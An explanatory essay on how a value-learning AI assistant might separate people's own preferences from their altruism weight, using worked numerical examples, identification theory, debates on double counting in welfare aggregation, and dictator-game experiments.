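# Telling what people want for themselves from how much they care about others: what behaviour in groups can reveal to a value learner

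## What are the two things to be told apart?

How people act in a group depends on both what they want for themselves and how much they care about what the others want. Economists and psychologists have tried to infer the two separately from behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face the same task, because software that acts for people often has to learn what they want by watching what they do.

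A parent watches horror films, but only ever with their son. One night the son is away, and the parent asks a digital assistant for something to watch. The assistant has years of viewing history, most of it horror and none of it from an evening when the parent was alone. That history could come from a parent who shares the son's taste for horror, in which case another horror film is a good suggestion, or from one who finds the films unpleasant and sits through them because the son loves them, in which case it is a bad one.

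*Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives a close parallel. A parent playing chess with their child makes weak moves on purpose, so that the child can enjoy winning or learn something. An observer who assumed the moves showed only what the parent wanted for themselves would conclude that the parent likes losing at chess, and would wrongly predict weak moves against a stranger.

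### Own reward, altruism weight and stake

The assistant is a value learner, a system that infers what people want from what they do so that it can act for them. As de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, people care about far more than their actions can show. A value learner therefore has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. That sample doesn't include the parent's evening alone.

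One widely used method is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores outcomes numerically, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour, assumes it is roughly optimal for some reward function, and infers that function. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and noted its main weakness, that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

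The method still works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application to Google Maps that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent. The paper contrasts this approach with imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring its purpose. A system that only imitated the parent would put on a horror film. An estimate of the parent's rewards can in principle be used to predict what the parent would choose on an evening unlike any in the record, if it is an estimate of the right reward.

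The two things to be told apart are a person's own reward and their altruism weight. A person's own reward, written r and called intrinsic reward in some papers, is how good an outcome is for that person, leaving aside any concern for others. The altruism weight, λ, is how much a person counts others' own rewards relative to their own. The pleasure a parent takes in a son's delight belongs under λ, not r. A person with λ = 0 is indifferent to others. A person with λ = 1 in a pair cares as much about the partner's own reward as about their own. A person with λ below zero is spiteful and will give something up to make others worse off.

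The reward that a person acts on is the effective reward, which combines the two. For person i in a group,

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average own reward of the other members).

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) use this form in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, and take their scale for λ from earlier psychological work by Sawyer. Because the others' rewards are averaged, someone with λ = 1 in a group of five gives each of the other four only a quarter of the weight they give their own reward. For all five to pursue the same total, each would need λ = 4. If everyone instead has λ = −1, the effective rewards add up to zero and the group plays a pure contest. The examples below use pairs, where the average is just the partner's own reward.

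An example with invented numbers shows how the two parents can look alike. Suppose one parent's own reward is −1 for a horror film and 1 for a comedy, while the son's is 4 for horror and 0 for comedy. If this parent has λ = 1, their effective reward is 3 for horror and 1 for comedy, so they watch horror. Another parent has λ = 0 and likes horror, with own rewards of 3 and 1. Both parents have the same effective rewards, so both choose horror when they watch with the son. Alone, the devoted parent would choose the comedy and the horror fan would choose horror.

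Choosing horror raises the son's own reward by 4. This difference is the stake, meaning how much a person's action changes another person's own reward. Only the difference affects the choice, so if the son were in a better mood and scored the films 14 and 10, the devoted parent would still choose the same film. If the son did not mind which film they watched, the stake would be zero, and even the most devoted parent would choose by their own taste.

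Social scientists more often measure the peer effect, which is the change in one person's behaviour caused by the behaviour or traits of others in the group. The devoted parent shows a peer effect, since the son's presence changes the choice of film. But a parent with λ = 0 could show the same effect if they enjoyed horror in company and found it too frightening alone. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, warned in general terms that researchers can learn little from data on outcomes alone about how society influences a person.

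### What more data can and cannot settle

Watching another thousand evenings with the son would not help the assistant tell the two explanations apart, because both predict what happens on every one of them.

Manski separates two ways in which data can fail to answer a question. A statistical problem comes from having a small sample and shrinks as the sample grows, while an identification problem would remain even with a sample of unlimited size. Larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers can already make, but new kinds of inference need new knowledge about the people under study or a different kind of data. Manski called identification "the core problem of the social sciences" in 1992, and in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) still judges it to be often the dominant difficulty in empirical work.

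*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines this idea exactly. Two values of a parameter are observationally equivalent if everything that unlimited data of a given kind would reveal could arise under either value. The data identify the parameter if no two different values are observationally equivalent, so that only one value could be true. Identification therefore depends on the kind of data. Evenings with the son are one kind, however many there are, and a single evening spent alone is another.

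Identification also depends on a model, a set of assumptions about how the behaviour arises and how the observer comes to see it. Lewbel holds that this is true even in an experiment with random assignment. In the film case, the model is the formula for effective reward and the assumption that people choose roughly what scores highest on it. λ is defined only within that formula, so it can't be identified without accepting the formula.

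Observational equivalence does no harm as long as circumstances stay the same. If the assistant only ever had to choose films for parent and son together, it would do equally well with either explanation. But Rawat and Rust show that reward functions which fit the same behaviour perfectly in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. The two explanations could therefore lead the assistant to choose different films for an evening without the son.

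### An example with two partners

A slightly richer example lets the two quantities be solved for. A worker chooses how much effort, x, to put into a task that also benefits a partner. Effort costs the worker x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. It brings the worker a·x, where a measures how rewarding the task is for them, and it brings the partner e·x, where e is the stake. The worker's own reward is therefore a·x − x²/2, and the effective reward is

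a·x − x²/2 + λ·e·x.

A small extra unit of effort adds a + λe in benefits and x in costs. The worker stops where the two are equal, which gives

x = a + λe.

Suppose the worker's partner, Ana, has a stake of 1, and an observer sees the worker put in an effort of 2.5. The observer then knows that a + λ = 2.5, which is one equation with two unknowns. The worker could be selfish and like the task a good deal (a = 2.5, λ = 0). They could also like it less and give Ana's reward half the weight of their own (a = 2, λ = 0.5), or like it less still and weigh the two rewards equally (a = 1.5, λ = 1). They could even be spiteful towards Ana (λ < 0) and like the task more than the selfish worker does (a > 2.5). The table gives the effort that each explanation predicts at three different stakes.

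| Liking for the task (a) | Altruism weight (λ) | Effort at stake 1 | Effort at stake 3 | Effort alone (stake 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The observation of 2.5 still rules out every pair of numbers that does not satisfy a + λ = 2.5. An observer who is confident that λ lies between 0 and 1 can therefore conclude that a lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Manski makes the general point that data may put bounds on a parameter even when they cannot fix its exact value.

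Now the same worker is paired with Ben, whose stake is 3, and puts in 3.5. Ben's equation is a + 3λ = 3.5. Subtracting Ana's leaves 2λ = 1, so λ = 0.5 and a = 2. For any two partners with stakes e₁ and e₂ and efforts x₁ and x₂,

λ = (x₂ − x₁) / (e₂ − e₁), and a = x₁ − λe₁.

The denominator is the difference between the stakes. If the worker's other partner is Carl, whose stake is 1 like Ana's, the worker puts in 2.5 again and the observer has the same equation twice, even if Carl is older or richer than Ana, or a stranger to her. A hundred partners with a stake of 1 would rule out none of the four rows of the table. An afternoon of working alone would give the observer a second, different stake, as Ben did, because the stake would be zero. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a related theorem for agents who plan over time.

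More data can solve a statistical problem but not an identification problem, and the same arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose that effort varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the observer averages 50 days with Ana and 50 with Ben. With stakes of 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben, the estimate of λ has a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0 or 1. If Ben's stake were 1.1, the standard error would be 1, which would make the estimate useless. The observer would need about 20,000 days with each partner to bring the standard error back down to 0.05. If Ben's stake were exactly 1, the same as Ana's, the observer could not estimate λ from any number of days.

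### What the example takes for granted

Ana and Ben give us two equations for two unknowns, so we always get an answer, even if the model is wrong. A third partner would let us test the model. At a stake of 2, the worker should put in an effort of 3, and any other effort would mean that some assumption is false.

The observer has to know the stakes. One who thinks Ben's stake is 2 when it is 3 will calculate λ = 1 and a = 1.5, and will mistake a moderately considerate worker for a much more devoted one. An observer who believes both stakes are half their true size makes a less damaging mistake, because they calculate a correctly but double λ. The worker has to know the stakes too, since nobody can take account of a benefit they are unaware of. Villin and Dimitrakakis similarly assume that people know each other's own rewards, which they consider reasonable among people who are familiar with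 one another.

The calculation also assumes that the worker has the same λ towards everyone. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume this too, to keep the setting simple. For many purposes this is a strong assumption, and for the parent in the opening case it is hardly believable, since few people care about a stranger as much as they do about their own child. Without it, a worker with a = 2.5 who is indifferent to Ana and has a λ of one third towards Ben would put in 2.5 with Ana and 3.5 with Ben, as observed. There are then three unknowns but only two equations, and each new partner adds one of each.

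Finally, the model assumes that the worker's only reasons to put in effort are liking the task and caring about the partner's reward. Enjoying gratitude is another obvious reason, and field studies of workers and donors have found more. Suppose the worker has a = 2 and λ = 0 but enjoys being thanked. Partners give thanks in proportion to the help they receive, and these thanks are worth 0.5·e·x to the worker. Effort is then 2 + 0.5e, which is 2.5 with Ana and 3.5 with Ben. The observer would report an altruism weight of 0.5, even though the worker would put in 2 for either partner if the partners could not find out who had helped them.

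## Why would an AI assistant need to tell them apart?

For some tasks, the assistant would not need to tell them apart. It can predict what the parent and son will watch next Friday from what they watched on past Fridays, and it can predict the worker's effort with Carl from their effort with Ana, since Carl's stake is the same as Ana's.

An AI assistant needs to separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others when it has to predict what someone wants around new people, add up the wishes of several people, or decide whether spite should count.

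### Predicting choices in new company

If a friend who mildly prefers comedy comes over on the night the son is away, the devoted parent will want a comedy, but the horror fan will still want horror. An assistant that mistakes one parent for the other will suggest the wrong film.

In the worker example, an observer who ignores care expects effort to stay the same when the partner changes, and is wrong by λ times the change in stake. If the worker has λ = 0.5 and moves from Ana (stake 1) to Ben (stake 3), the error is one unit of effort. If λ were 0.05, the error would be a tenth of a unit and hardly worth correcting. An assistant therefore doesn't need to separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others if it knows that they care little or that stakes barely differ within the group. Assistants that work alongside people also have to make these predictions. In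 a simulated kitchen described later, an AI meant to be kind failed to help.

### Counting the same person twice

An assistant that adds up people's wishes may need to separate what they want for themselves from their care for others, even if they always keep the same company. Suppose a neighbour hears the film through the wall, and horror leaves the neighbour 3 worse off than comedy would. The son gains 4 from horror. If the parent is the horror fan, who gains 2, the three people together are 3 better off with horror. If the parent is the devoted one, who loses 2, they are 1 worse off. The two parents behave identically, but horror does more good overall with the horror fan, and comedy does more with the devoted parent.

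An assistant that added up effective rewards would choose horror in both households. It would credit the devoted parent with a gain of 2 (the son's gain of 4 minus the parent's own loss of 2) and then add the son's 4 a second time.

The double counting is easier to see with someone who gains nothing herself. An assistant has to choose between option X, which gives Ana an own reward of 5, and option Y, which gives Ben 6. Ana's mother gets nothing from either, but she gives Ana's reward half the weight of her own. (The weights here attach to particular people, not to the average of a group.)

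| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 |
| Ana's mother, through her care for Ana | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total of own rewards | 5 | 6 |
| Total of effective rewards | 7.5 | 6 |

Own rewards favour Y, but effective rewards favour X. The mother's 2.5 is Ana's 5 counted again at half weight, and any weight above 0.2 would have changed the result. An assistant could easily double-count in this way without noticing. The mother would argue for X as hard as someone who stood to gain 2.5 from it, so an assistant that took her behaviour as a sign of her own interests would record 2.5 as her own reward.

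Adding up people's effective rewards multiplies each person's own reward by one plus the total weight others give it. Under the averaging formula used earlier, if everyone has the same λ, that multiplier is 1 + λ for each person, so the ranking of the options stays the same as long as λ is above −1. Double counting can change decisions when some people receive more care than others.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought this kind of equality deceptive even when nobody is counted twice, as here, where Ana's wish and her mother's each count once. In a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, on race and law school admissions, he separated personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what others get. He imagined a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre. If people who never swim support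 the pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own. Theatregoers are then less likely to get what they want, because fewer people admire them. Ben is in the same position. He would gain more than Ana, but he loses because nobody is as fond of him as Ana's mother is of her.

Dworkin returned to the argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where, as BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it, the right to equal consideration covers personal preferences but not external ones. His rule excludes kind wishes as well as hostile ones. Sen and Williams (1982) point out in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that anyone who ranks personal preferences above external ones has given up the idea that welfare alone determines how good an outcome is. They are willing to consider giving it up. A man may prefer not to read a certain book and feel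 even more strongly that a woman should not read it, and they deny that the second desire must be more important just because it is stronger.

Dworkin also doubted that anyone could always make the separation. A white student's preference for white classmates seems to be a personal preference about company, but it often depends on contempt for black people. In such cases, he wrote, "no practical test for measuring preferences" could separate the two elements. He therefore rejected any argument from total welfare that used such preferences to justify a disadvantage to the minority. Better estimates of r and λ would not remove this difficulty. The student's enjoyment of the company is part of r, however it arose, so a total of people's own rewards would still include the prejudice.

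### A robot that favours the selfish

The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the same arithmetic to a robot. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a world of two people, Alice and Bob, whose overall utilities are

U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B and U_B = w_B + C_BA × w_A.

Here w is a person's own well-being, which corresponds to own reward, and C_AB is a "caring factor" for how much Alice cares about Bob. The robot tries to make U_A + U_B as large as possible. Collecting terms gives

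(1 + C_BA) × w_A + (1 + C_AB) × w_B.

Alice's well-being therefore counts more when Bob cares more about her. If Bob is kind and Alice is selfish, the robot will protect Bob from Alice's worst behaviour but will typically leave him with less than she gets.

Russell concedes that this may look grossly unfair, but argues that in this simple model Bob would be content with it, and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself. The formulas do not support that last claim. Suppose the robot has divided some money between them so that the total is as high as possible. Moving one more pound from Alice to Bob then leaves the total almost unchanged. Alice is selfish, so the transfer makes her worse off, and Bob must therefore be better off.

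Suppose the robot has £100 to divide, each person's well-being rises with the logarithm of what they get, and Bob's caring factor is 0.5. The robot gives Alice £60 and Bob £40. If Bob could choose, he would keep about £67 and give Alice £33. Russell asks anyone who finds Bob's contentment unrealistic to imagine that Alice is his newborn daughter. But even if Bob cared twice as much about her as about himself, he would give her £67, while the robot would give her £75. The robot is more generous with Bob's share than Bob would be because it counts Alice's well-being twice, once for her and again because Bob cares about it. A robot that added up only each person's own well-being would give them £50 each.

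### Spite and envy

Many people who would count a mother's love would not count a neighbour's malice. The economist John Harsanyi held that view, in a chapter that Sen and Williams reprinted. He defended what he called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the only final test of what is good for that person. By wants he meant what people would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. But he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total, even when they would survive better facts and careful reasoning. He argued that concern for others' welfare rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help them hurt another out of malice. He still counted spiteful people as members of the moral community, and excluded only the hostile part of their personality.

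Suppose Ana also has a neighbour who gives her reward a weight of −0.4. Counting everyone's wishes, X now scores 5 + 2.5 − 2 = 5.5 and loses to Y's 6. Harsanyi's rule excludes the neighbour's −2, so X wins 7.5 to 6. Dworkin's rule also excludes the mother's 2.5, so Y wins 6 to 5. An assistant can't apply either rule unless it knows which part of each person's wishes concerns Ana.

Spite can be hard to spot from behaviour alone. Russell distinguishes it from ordinary greed. A greedy Alice will shrink Bob's share of a pie to enlarge her own, whereas a spiteful Alice is glad to see him with less even when she gains nothing. If Alice takes most of the pie, an observer who cannot separate r from λ cannot tell whether she is greedy or spiteful. Russell agrees with Harsanyi that designers may reasonably, if cautiously, bias a machine against spite. A machine that learns sadists' preferences need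 not behave like them, so it can estimate a negative λ without acting on it.

Envy and pride are harder to exclude. Russell gives Alice an envy coefficient E, for how much it hurts her when Bob has more than she does, and a pride coefficient P, for how much she enjoys having more than Bob. Her utility becomes

U_A = w_A + C × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) + P × (w_A − w_B),

which simplifies to

U_A = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B.

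Envy and pride thus reduce the weight on Bob's well-being just as spite would. Suppose Alice has C = 0.75 and E + P = 0.25. Her utility is 1.25 × w_A + 0.5 × w_B. Dividing by 1.25, which changes none of her choices, gives w_A + 0.4 × w_B. A different Alice, with C = 0.4 and no envy or pride, has exactly the same utility. Russell says it is hard to distinguish a caring but envious person from one who cares only a little, but in this formula no choice could distinguish them.

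An observer who estimated λ = 0.4 would be right about both women. But a robot meant to ignore envy and honour care would need 0.75 for one and 0.4 for the other. Separating a person's own reward from their altruism is therefore not always enough for an assistant that follows Harsanyi's rule. Russell also has doubts about the rule itself, since pride and envy are so common, and may matter so much to self-esteem, that ignoring them could do damage.

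### The same dispute over public money

Economists face the double-counting problem when they judge whether a public project is worth its cost. They often estimate what each person would pay for the project and add up the amounts, which often include what people would pay for benefits to others. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest. On average, people there said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Whether economists count such answers could determine whether many projects are judged worthwhile. According to Bergstrom, Milgrom (1993) argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* that only private valuations should count. Hanemann replied that altruistic values are as legitimate as any others.

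Bergstrom illustrates the problem with the example of a couple who can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. It has a study that only she would use and a lounge that only he would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits total $300 if the $50 sums count and $200 if they don't, so whether the couple should rent the flat seems to depend on whether those sums count.

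If the two split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and is $25 worse off. Each also cares half as much about the other's $25 loss as about their own, which adds another $12.50 to the loss. They should turn the flat down, and caring about each other gives them more reason to do so. The figure of $300 is misleading because it includes each person's pleasure at the other's new room but not their regret at the other's higher rent. Counting both would lead to the same decision as counting neither.

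Bergstrom proves a more general result for people who care about one another's well-being as each person judges their own, which economists call pure altruism. If the private values of a project add up to more than its cost, the cost can be shared in a way that leaves everyone better off. Some projects that fail this test would also leave everyone better off. Suppose a father values each dollar of benefit to his son at 1.5 times a dollar of his own, and a project would cost the father $100 and be worth $80 to the son. The project fails the test, but both would welcome it because the father values his son's benefit at $120. The father would do better still by giving his son the $100.

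Bergstrom therefore looks at cases where no such gift remains. In those cases, under fairly weak technical assumptions, we can tell from private values whether a public good should grow or shrink. If a small increase is not worth its cost in private terms, no increase of any size can benefit everyone. However, everyone can still accept a large project that fails the private test.

Altruistic values can also change the decision when people care about only one part of others' lives. Suppose each member of the couple wants the other to have a room but does not mind what the other pays for it. Each now gains $100 + $50 − $125 = $25, so both want the flat. Jones-Lee studied such concern for other people's safety and found, as Bergstrom reports, that the right measure of benefit then lies between the private total and the total that includes altruism. The formula for effective reward used here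 does not cover such concern, because λ applies to everything that makes up another person's own reward.

Analysts can sometimes separate what people want for themselves from their concern for others by asking them directly. Bergstrom suggests asking people what they would pay for only the benefits they would enjoy themselves, and an assistant could ask its users a similar question. The method works best for things like car safety, where people can easily imagine a device that protects only them. It is much harder to apply to the survival of the whooping crane, which people may value even if they never expect to see one.

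### Caring as part of what a person wants

Hanemann's objection applies to assistants as well as to surveys. People's concern for others is part of what they want, and an assistant that removes it is overriding them. Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that such concern is not an indirect way of seeking one's own happiness. Parents who make sacrifices for their children may enjoy doing so, but their main aim is the children's happiness. On this view, Ana's mother wants option X as sincerely as Ben wants option Y, and an assistant that removes her 2.5 ignores the only thing she wants here.

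The objection is very strong when the assistant acts for one person. If the mother asks for help using her savings, an assistant that looked only at her own reward might book her a holiday when she wants to pay Ana's university fees. The assistant should follow her effective reward, and this involves no double counting because it isn't adding her wishes to anyone else's. The objection is weaker when the assistant divides something among several people. The mother can still use what she owns to help Ana, but Ben can fairly complain if he gets less from a common pot because fewer people love him.

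Even an assistant that always followed effective rewards would need to know how much of them came from caring about others. Suppose Ana's mother has been paying her university fees, and Ana wins a scholarship that covers them. If her mother was paying for Ana's sake, she would now want to spend the money on something else that helps Ana. If she mainly enjoyed being a benefactor of the university, she might go on giving to it. The earlier payments look the same in both cases, so the assistant would have to ask the mother or act without being sure.

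## What do choices with known stakes reveal?

Experimental economists avoid much of the difficulty by designing the choices themselves. They set in advance how much money each option pays everyone involved, so they know the stakes exactly.

Their simplest tool is the dictator game. One person, the dictator, chooses how much money goes to themselves and how much to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say and can't reward or punish the dictator, so selfish people have no strategic reason to be generous. If the dictator's own reward is just the money they take home, a dictator who gives some away must care about what the stranger gets, or have a motive that the formula for effective reward leaves out.

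### Changing the price of giving

Suppose a dictator can choose between $10 for each person and $9 for themselves with $14 for the stranger. The second option costs the dictator $1 and gives the stranger $4 more, so the price of giving is 25 cents for each dollar received. Choosing it changes the dictator's effective reward by 4λ − 1, so they will give if λ is above 0.25 and keep the money if it is below, and two more menus narrow the range for λ.

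| Cost to the dictator | Gain to the stranger | Price of giving | Choice | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 | 0.25 | Gives | λ is at least 0.25 |
| $1 | $2 | 0.50 | Keeps | λ is at most 0.5 |
| $2 | $5 | 0.40 | Gives | λ is at least 0.4 |

This dictator's λ, which is in effect the price at which the dictator stops giving, lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Further menus with prices in that range would narrow the estimate.

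In the earlier example, an observer who already knew how much the worker liked the task could have worked out λ from the effort with Ana alone. Paying people in money gives the observer that missing number.

### Do people give consistently?

The method works only if a person's λ is stable across choices. Someone who gives at a price of 50 cents but refuses at 25 cents has no λ that fits both choices. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people contradict themselves in this way. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous student. A token was worth between 1 and 4 points, often more to one person than to the other, and each point was worth 10 cents. Most students made eight decisions, and 34 made eleven. The experimenters then carried out one of each student's decisions, chosen at random.

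GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, requires consistent choices. If someone picks split A when they could have had split B, they should not later pick B when they could have had A with money to spare. The rule also covers longer chains of choices. Anyone who obeys it behaves as if they were maximising some well-behaved utility function of the two payoffs. Only 3 of the 176 students broke the rule by more than a small margin. The test was demanding, since 78 percent of simulated students who chose at random broke the rule on eight menus, and 95 percent did on eleven.

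But people can choose consistently without fitting the formula with a single λ. Forty students kept everything, as people with λ = 0 would. Eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them, as people with λ = 1 would. Another 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and no single λ describes them. On one menu, each of 40 tokens was worth 30 cents to the dictator and 10 cents to the other student. An equaliser gave up $9 to give the other student $3, leaving both with $3, which implies a λ of at least 3. On another menu, with the values reversed, the equaliser again stopped at $3 each, although giving the other student a further dollar would have cost only 33 cents. That implies a λ of at most a third.

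The remaining 100 students fitted none of these patterns exactly. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone to the nearest pattern, 47 percent were closest to selfish, 30 percent to equalising and 22 percent to maximising the total.

They also looked for spite by letting the 34 students in the last session choose how much the points were worth, from 0 to 10 cents each. In one case the student held 10 points and the other person held 130, so they would get $1 and $13 at 10 cents a point, or $0.60 and $7.80 at 6 cents. Eight of the 34 reduced the value at least once, mostly when they were behind. A constant negative λ does not explain this well either. In that case, anyone with λ below −1/13 should have cut the value to zero and anyone above it should have left the value at 10 cents, but only one student ever chose zero in any case.

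### Caring more when ahead

Both the equalisers and the spiteful students seem to have cared about who was ahead. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin allowed for this in their formula by giving each person one weight for when they have more than the other person and a second for when they have less. They ran 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley.

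Two of the games show why a single weight would fit poorly. In both, a player could give up 100 units of money to bring the other player 400, so each unit received cost the giver a quarter of a unit. In the Berkeley game, giving took the giver from 700 to 600 and the other player from 200 to 600, and 73 percent gave. In the Barcelona game, giving took the giver from 600 to 500 and the other player from 300 to 700, which left the giver behind, and only 33 percent gave. The groups were small (22 and 36 people) and came from different universities, but the pattern held across the full set of games.

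Charness and Rabin pooled 903 decisions and estimated that people put a weight of 0.423 on the other person's payoff when ahead and −0.014 when behind, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their weights on the two payoffs add up to one, so a weight of 0.423 on the other person leaves 0.577 on oneself, and λ is 0.423 divided by 0.577, or about 0.73. On average, people who were ahead would give up about 73 cents to bring the other person a dollar, and people who were behind would give up almost nothing.

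People vary more than that average shows. In another game, about half of players accepted 375 instead of 400 so that the other player would get 750 instead of 400, even though this left them with half as much as the other player. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same preferences, plus some random error, and Charness and Rabin caution that it also depends on which games they chose.

The other player's earlier behaviour also mattered. In one version of this game, the other player had first turned down 550 each in the hope of getting 750. The share of people willing to make the sacrifice fell from 48 to 7 percent in Barcelona, and from 50 to 18 percent in Berkeley. The payoffs on offer were the same, so an observer who knew only those payoffs would have concluded that these people were much less altruistic.

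### Different kinds of giver

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, gave 174 Swiss university students enough choices to sort them into types. Each student played 39 dictator games with two options, and 78 more in which the other player had first done something kind or unkind. Three months later they played all of them again. The researchers looked for the number of types that sorted people most clearly, without deciding in advance what the types would be, and found three.

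| Type | Share of students | Would pay to give the other $1 when ahead | Would pay to give the other $1 when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | no significant amount | would pay 78 cents to take $1 away |

These amounts can be read directly as λ, so the strong altruists have a λ of 0.86 when ahead and 0.19 when behind. The types kept the same character over the three months. They also helped predict what the students did in other games, almost as well as separate estimates for each student. But one prediction failed. The estimated weights of the students who hated being behind implied that they would never repay other people's trust, yet they did when it was fairly cheap.

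Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, whereas nearly a quarter of Andreoni and Miller's students kept everything. The prices of giving could explain the difference. The lowest price Andreoni and Miller offered was 25 cents, and most of their students never saw one below 33 cents. At those prices, a moderate altruist with a λ of 0.15 would have kept everything, just as a selfish person would. Andreoni and Miller note that the students they call selfish might respond to a wider range of prices. Bruhin and colleagues offered much cheaper giving, so they could tell moderate altruists from selfish people.

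We can't take any of these numbers as typical of people in general. When Bruhin and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all their Swiss students, the λ when ahead was 0.33, less than half the figure from Barcelona and Berkeley. They also cite Kerschbamer and Muller's study of 3,500 people in Germany. About two thirds of those people disliked inequality both when ahead and when behind, a pattern that formed no separate type among the Swiss students.

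### Learning someone's motives from a few choices

People make inferences of this kind about each other all the time, and Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. In one experiment, 83 students watched four computer characters choose between pairs of payoffs and predicted what each would choose next. Each character gave fixed weights to its own payoff and the other player's: one valued both equally, one was selfish, one wanted to gain while the other lost, and one preferred to lose.

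A single choice often did not show how much a character cared about the other player. A character that took an option worth 2 more to itself and 4 more to the other player could have been either the selfish one or the one that valued both players equally. If it gave up 2 so that the other player gained 4, it was not the selfish one.

Stanley and colleagues modelled the students as Bayesian learners, who start with a range of beliefs about someone's weights and shift towards the weights that make each new choice more likely. This model predicted the students' answers much better than a version that never learned. It also beat more than 15,000 models in which observers sort people into a handful of types. In simulations, observers who started out open-minded had estimates that closely tracked the choosers' true altruism after 25 rounds, while those who started out confident hardly learned.

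In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting, with payoffs of 1 to 5 points. The researchers compared 476 formulas for the choosers' preferences. The best had seven parameters: self-interest, altruism, envy when behind, guilt when ahead, and three exponents that let large payoffs count for more or less than in proportion to their size. The self-interest parameter averaged 0.68. The altruism parameter averaged only 0.05 and was negative for about half of the choosers.

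This does not show that half of the students were spiteful. They were playing for points, not money, and met the same partners repeatedly, so some may have been retaliating. A chooser with negative altruism could also be generous when ahead, because guilt, which averaged 0.26, is a separate parameter.

The model also has an identification problem. Stanley and colleagues point out that if payoffs count in simple proportion, a single term for the gap between the players explains nothing that self-interest and altruism could not already explain. Splitting the gap into envy and guilt does not solve this on its own, although they suggest it does. Adding 0.1 to the weights on self-interest and guilt, and subtracting 0.1 from those on altruism and envy, leaves the total unchanged for every pair of payoffs. For a chooser with 5 points whose partner has 2, self-interest adds 0.5, guilt subtracts 0.3,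 altruism subtracts 0.2 and envy changes nothing. Only the exponents separate altruism from guilt and envy, so the estimated share of people with negative altruism depends heavily on having the right curves.

### Treating money as own reward

All the estimates of λ from dictator games rest on the assumptions that a person's own reward is the money they receive and that a dollar is worth as much to one person as to the other. Suppose a dictator has a λ of 0.25 but believes that the stranger is poor and would benefit twice as much from a dollar. They will give whenever it costs them less than 50 cents to give the stranger a dollar, and the experimenter will report a λ of 0.5. As Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) point out in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, any model of altruistic preferences has to compare the value of outcomes between people in some way. A dictator may also enjoy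 giving or feel pressured to give, which would make their λ look higher than it is.

Experimenters can at least make the assumption plausible by using small sums and anonymous strangers. A value learner observing ordinary life can't set these conditions, so it has to infer people's own rewards and stakes as well as λ.

The assistant also can't simply use a λ measured in the laboratory. Among the Swiss students alone, λ when ahead ranged from about zero to 0.86, depending on the type, and the experiment measured only how they treated strangers.

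### Caring about someone's total satisfaction

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's own rewards would leave one question open. The formula for effective reward assumes that people care about each other's own rewards. But a mother may want her daughter to be satisfied with life as a whole, including the satisfaction the daughter takes in other people's happiness. If two people care about each other in this way, their total utilities depend on each other:

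U₁ = r₁ + aU₂ and U₂ = r₂ + bU₁.

This looks like an endless loop, since each person is pleased that the other is pleased. But substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = r₁ + ar₂ + abU₁, and therefore

U₁ = (r₁ + a·r₂) / (1 − ab).

As long as a and b are not negative and ab is below 1, the denominator is positive and raises every option's score in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which option scores highest. Person 1 therefore makes the same choices as someone with λ = a who cares only about the other's own reward. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, for example, U₁ is 1.25r₁ + 0.625r₂, and the second weight is still half the first. No dictator game between these two people could show which kind of care they have. Allowing for random error does not help, because raising every score by 25 percent has the same effect on choices as making them a little less random.

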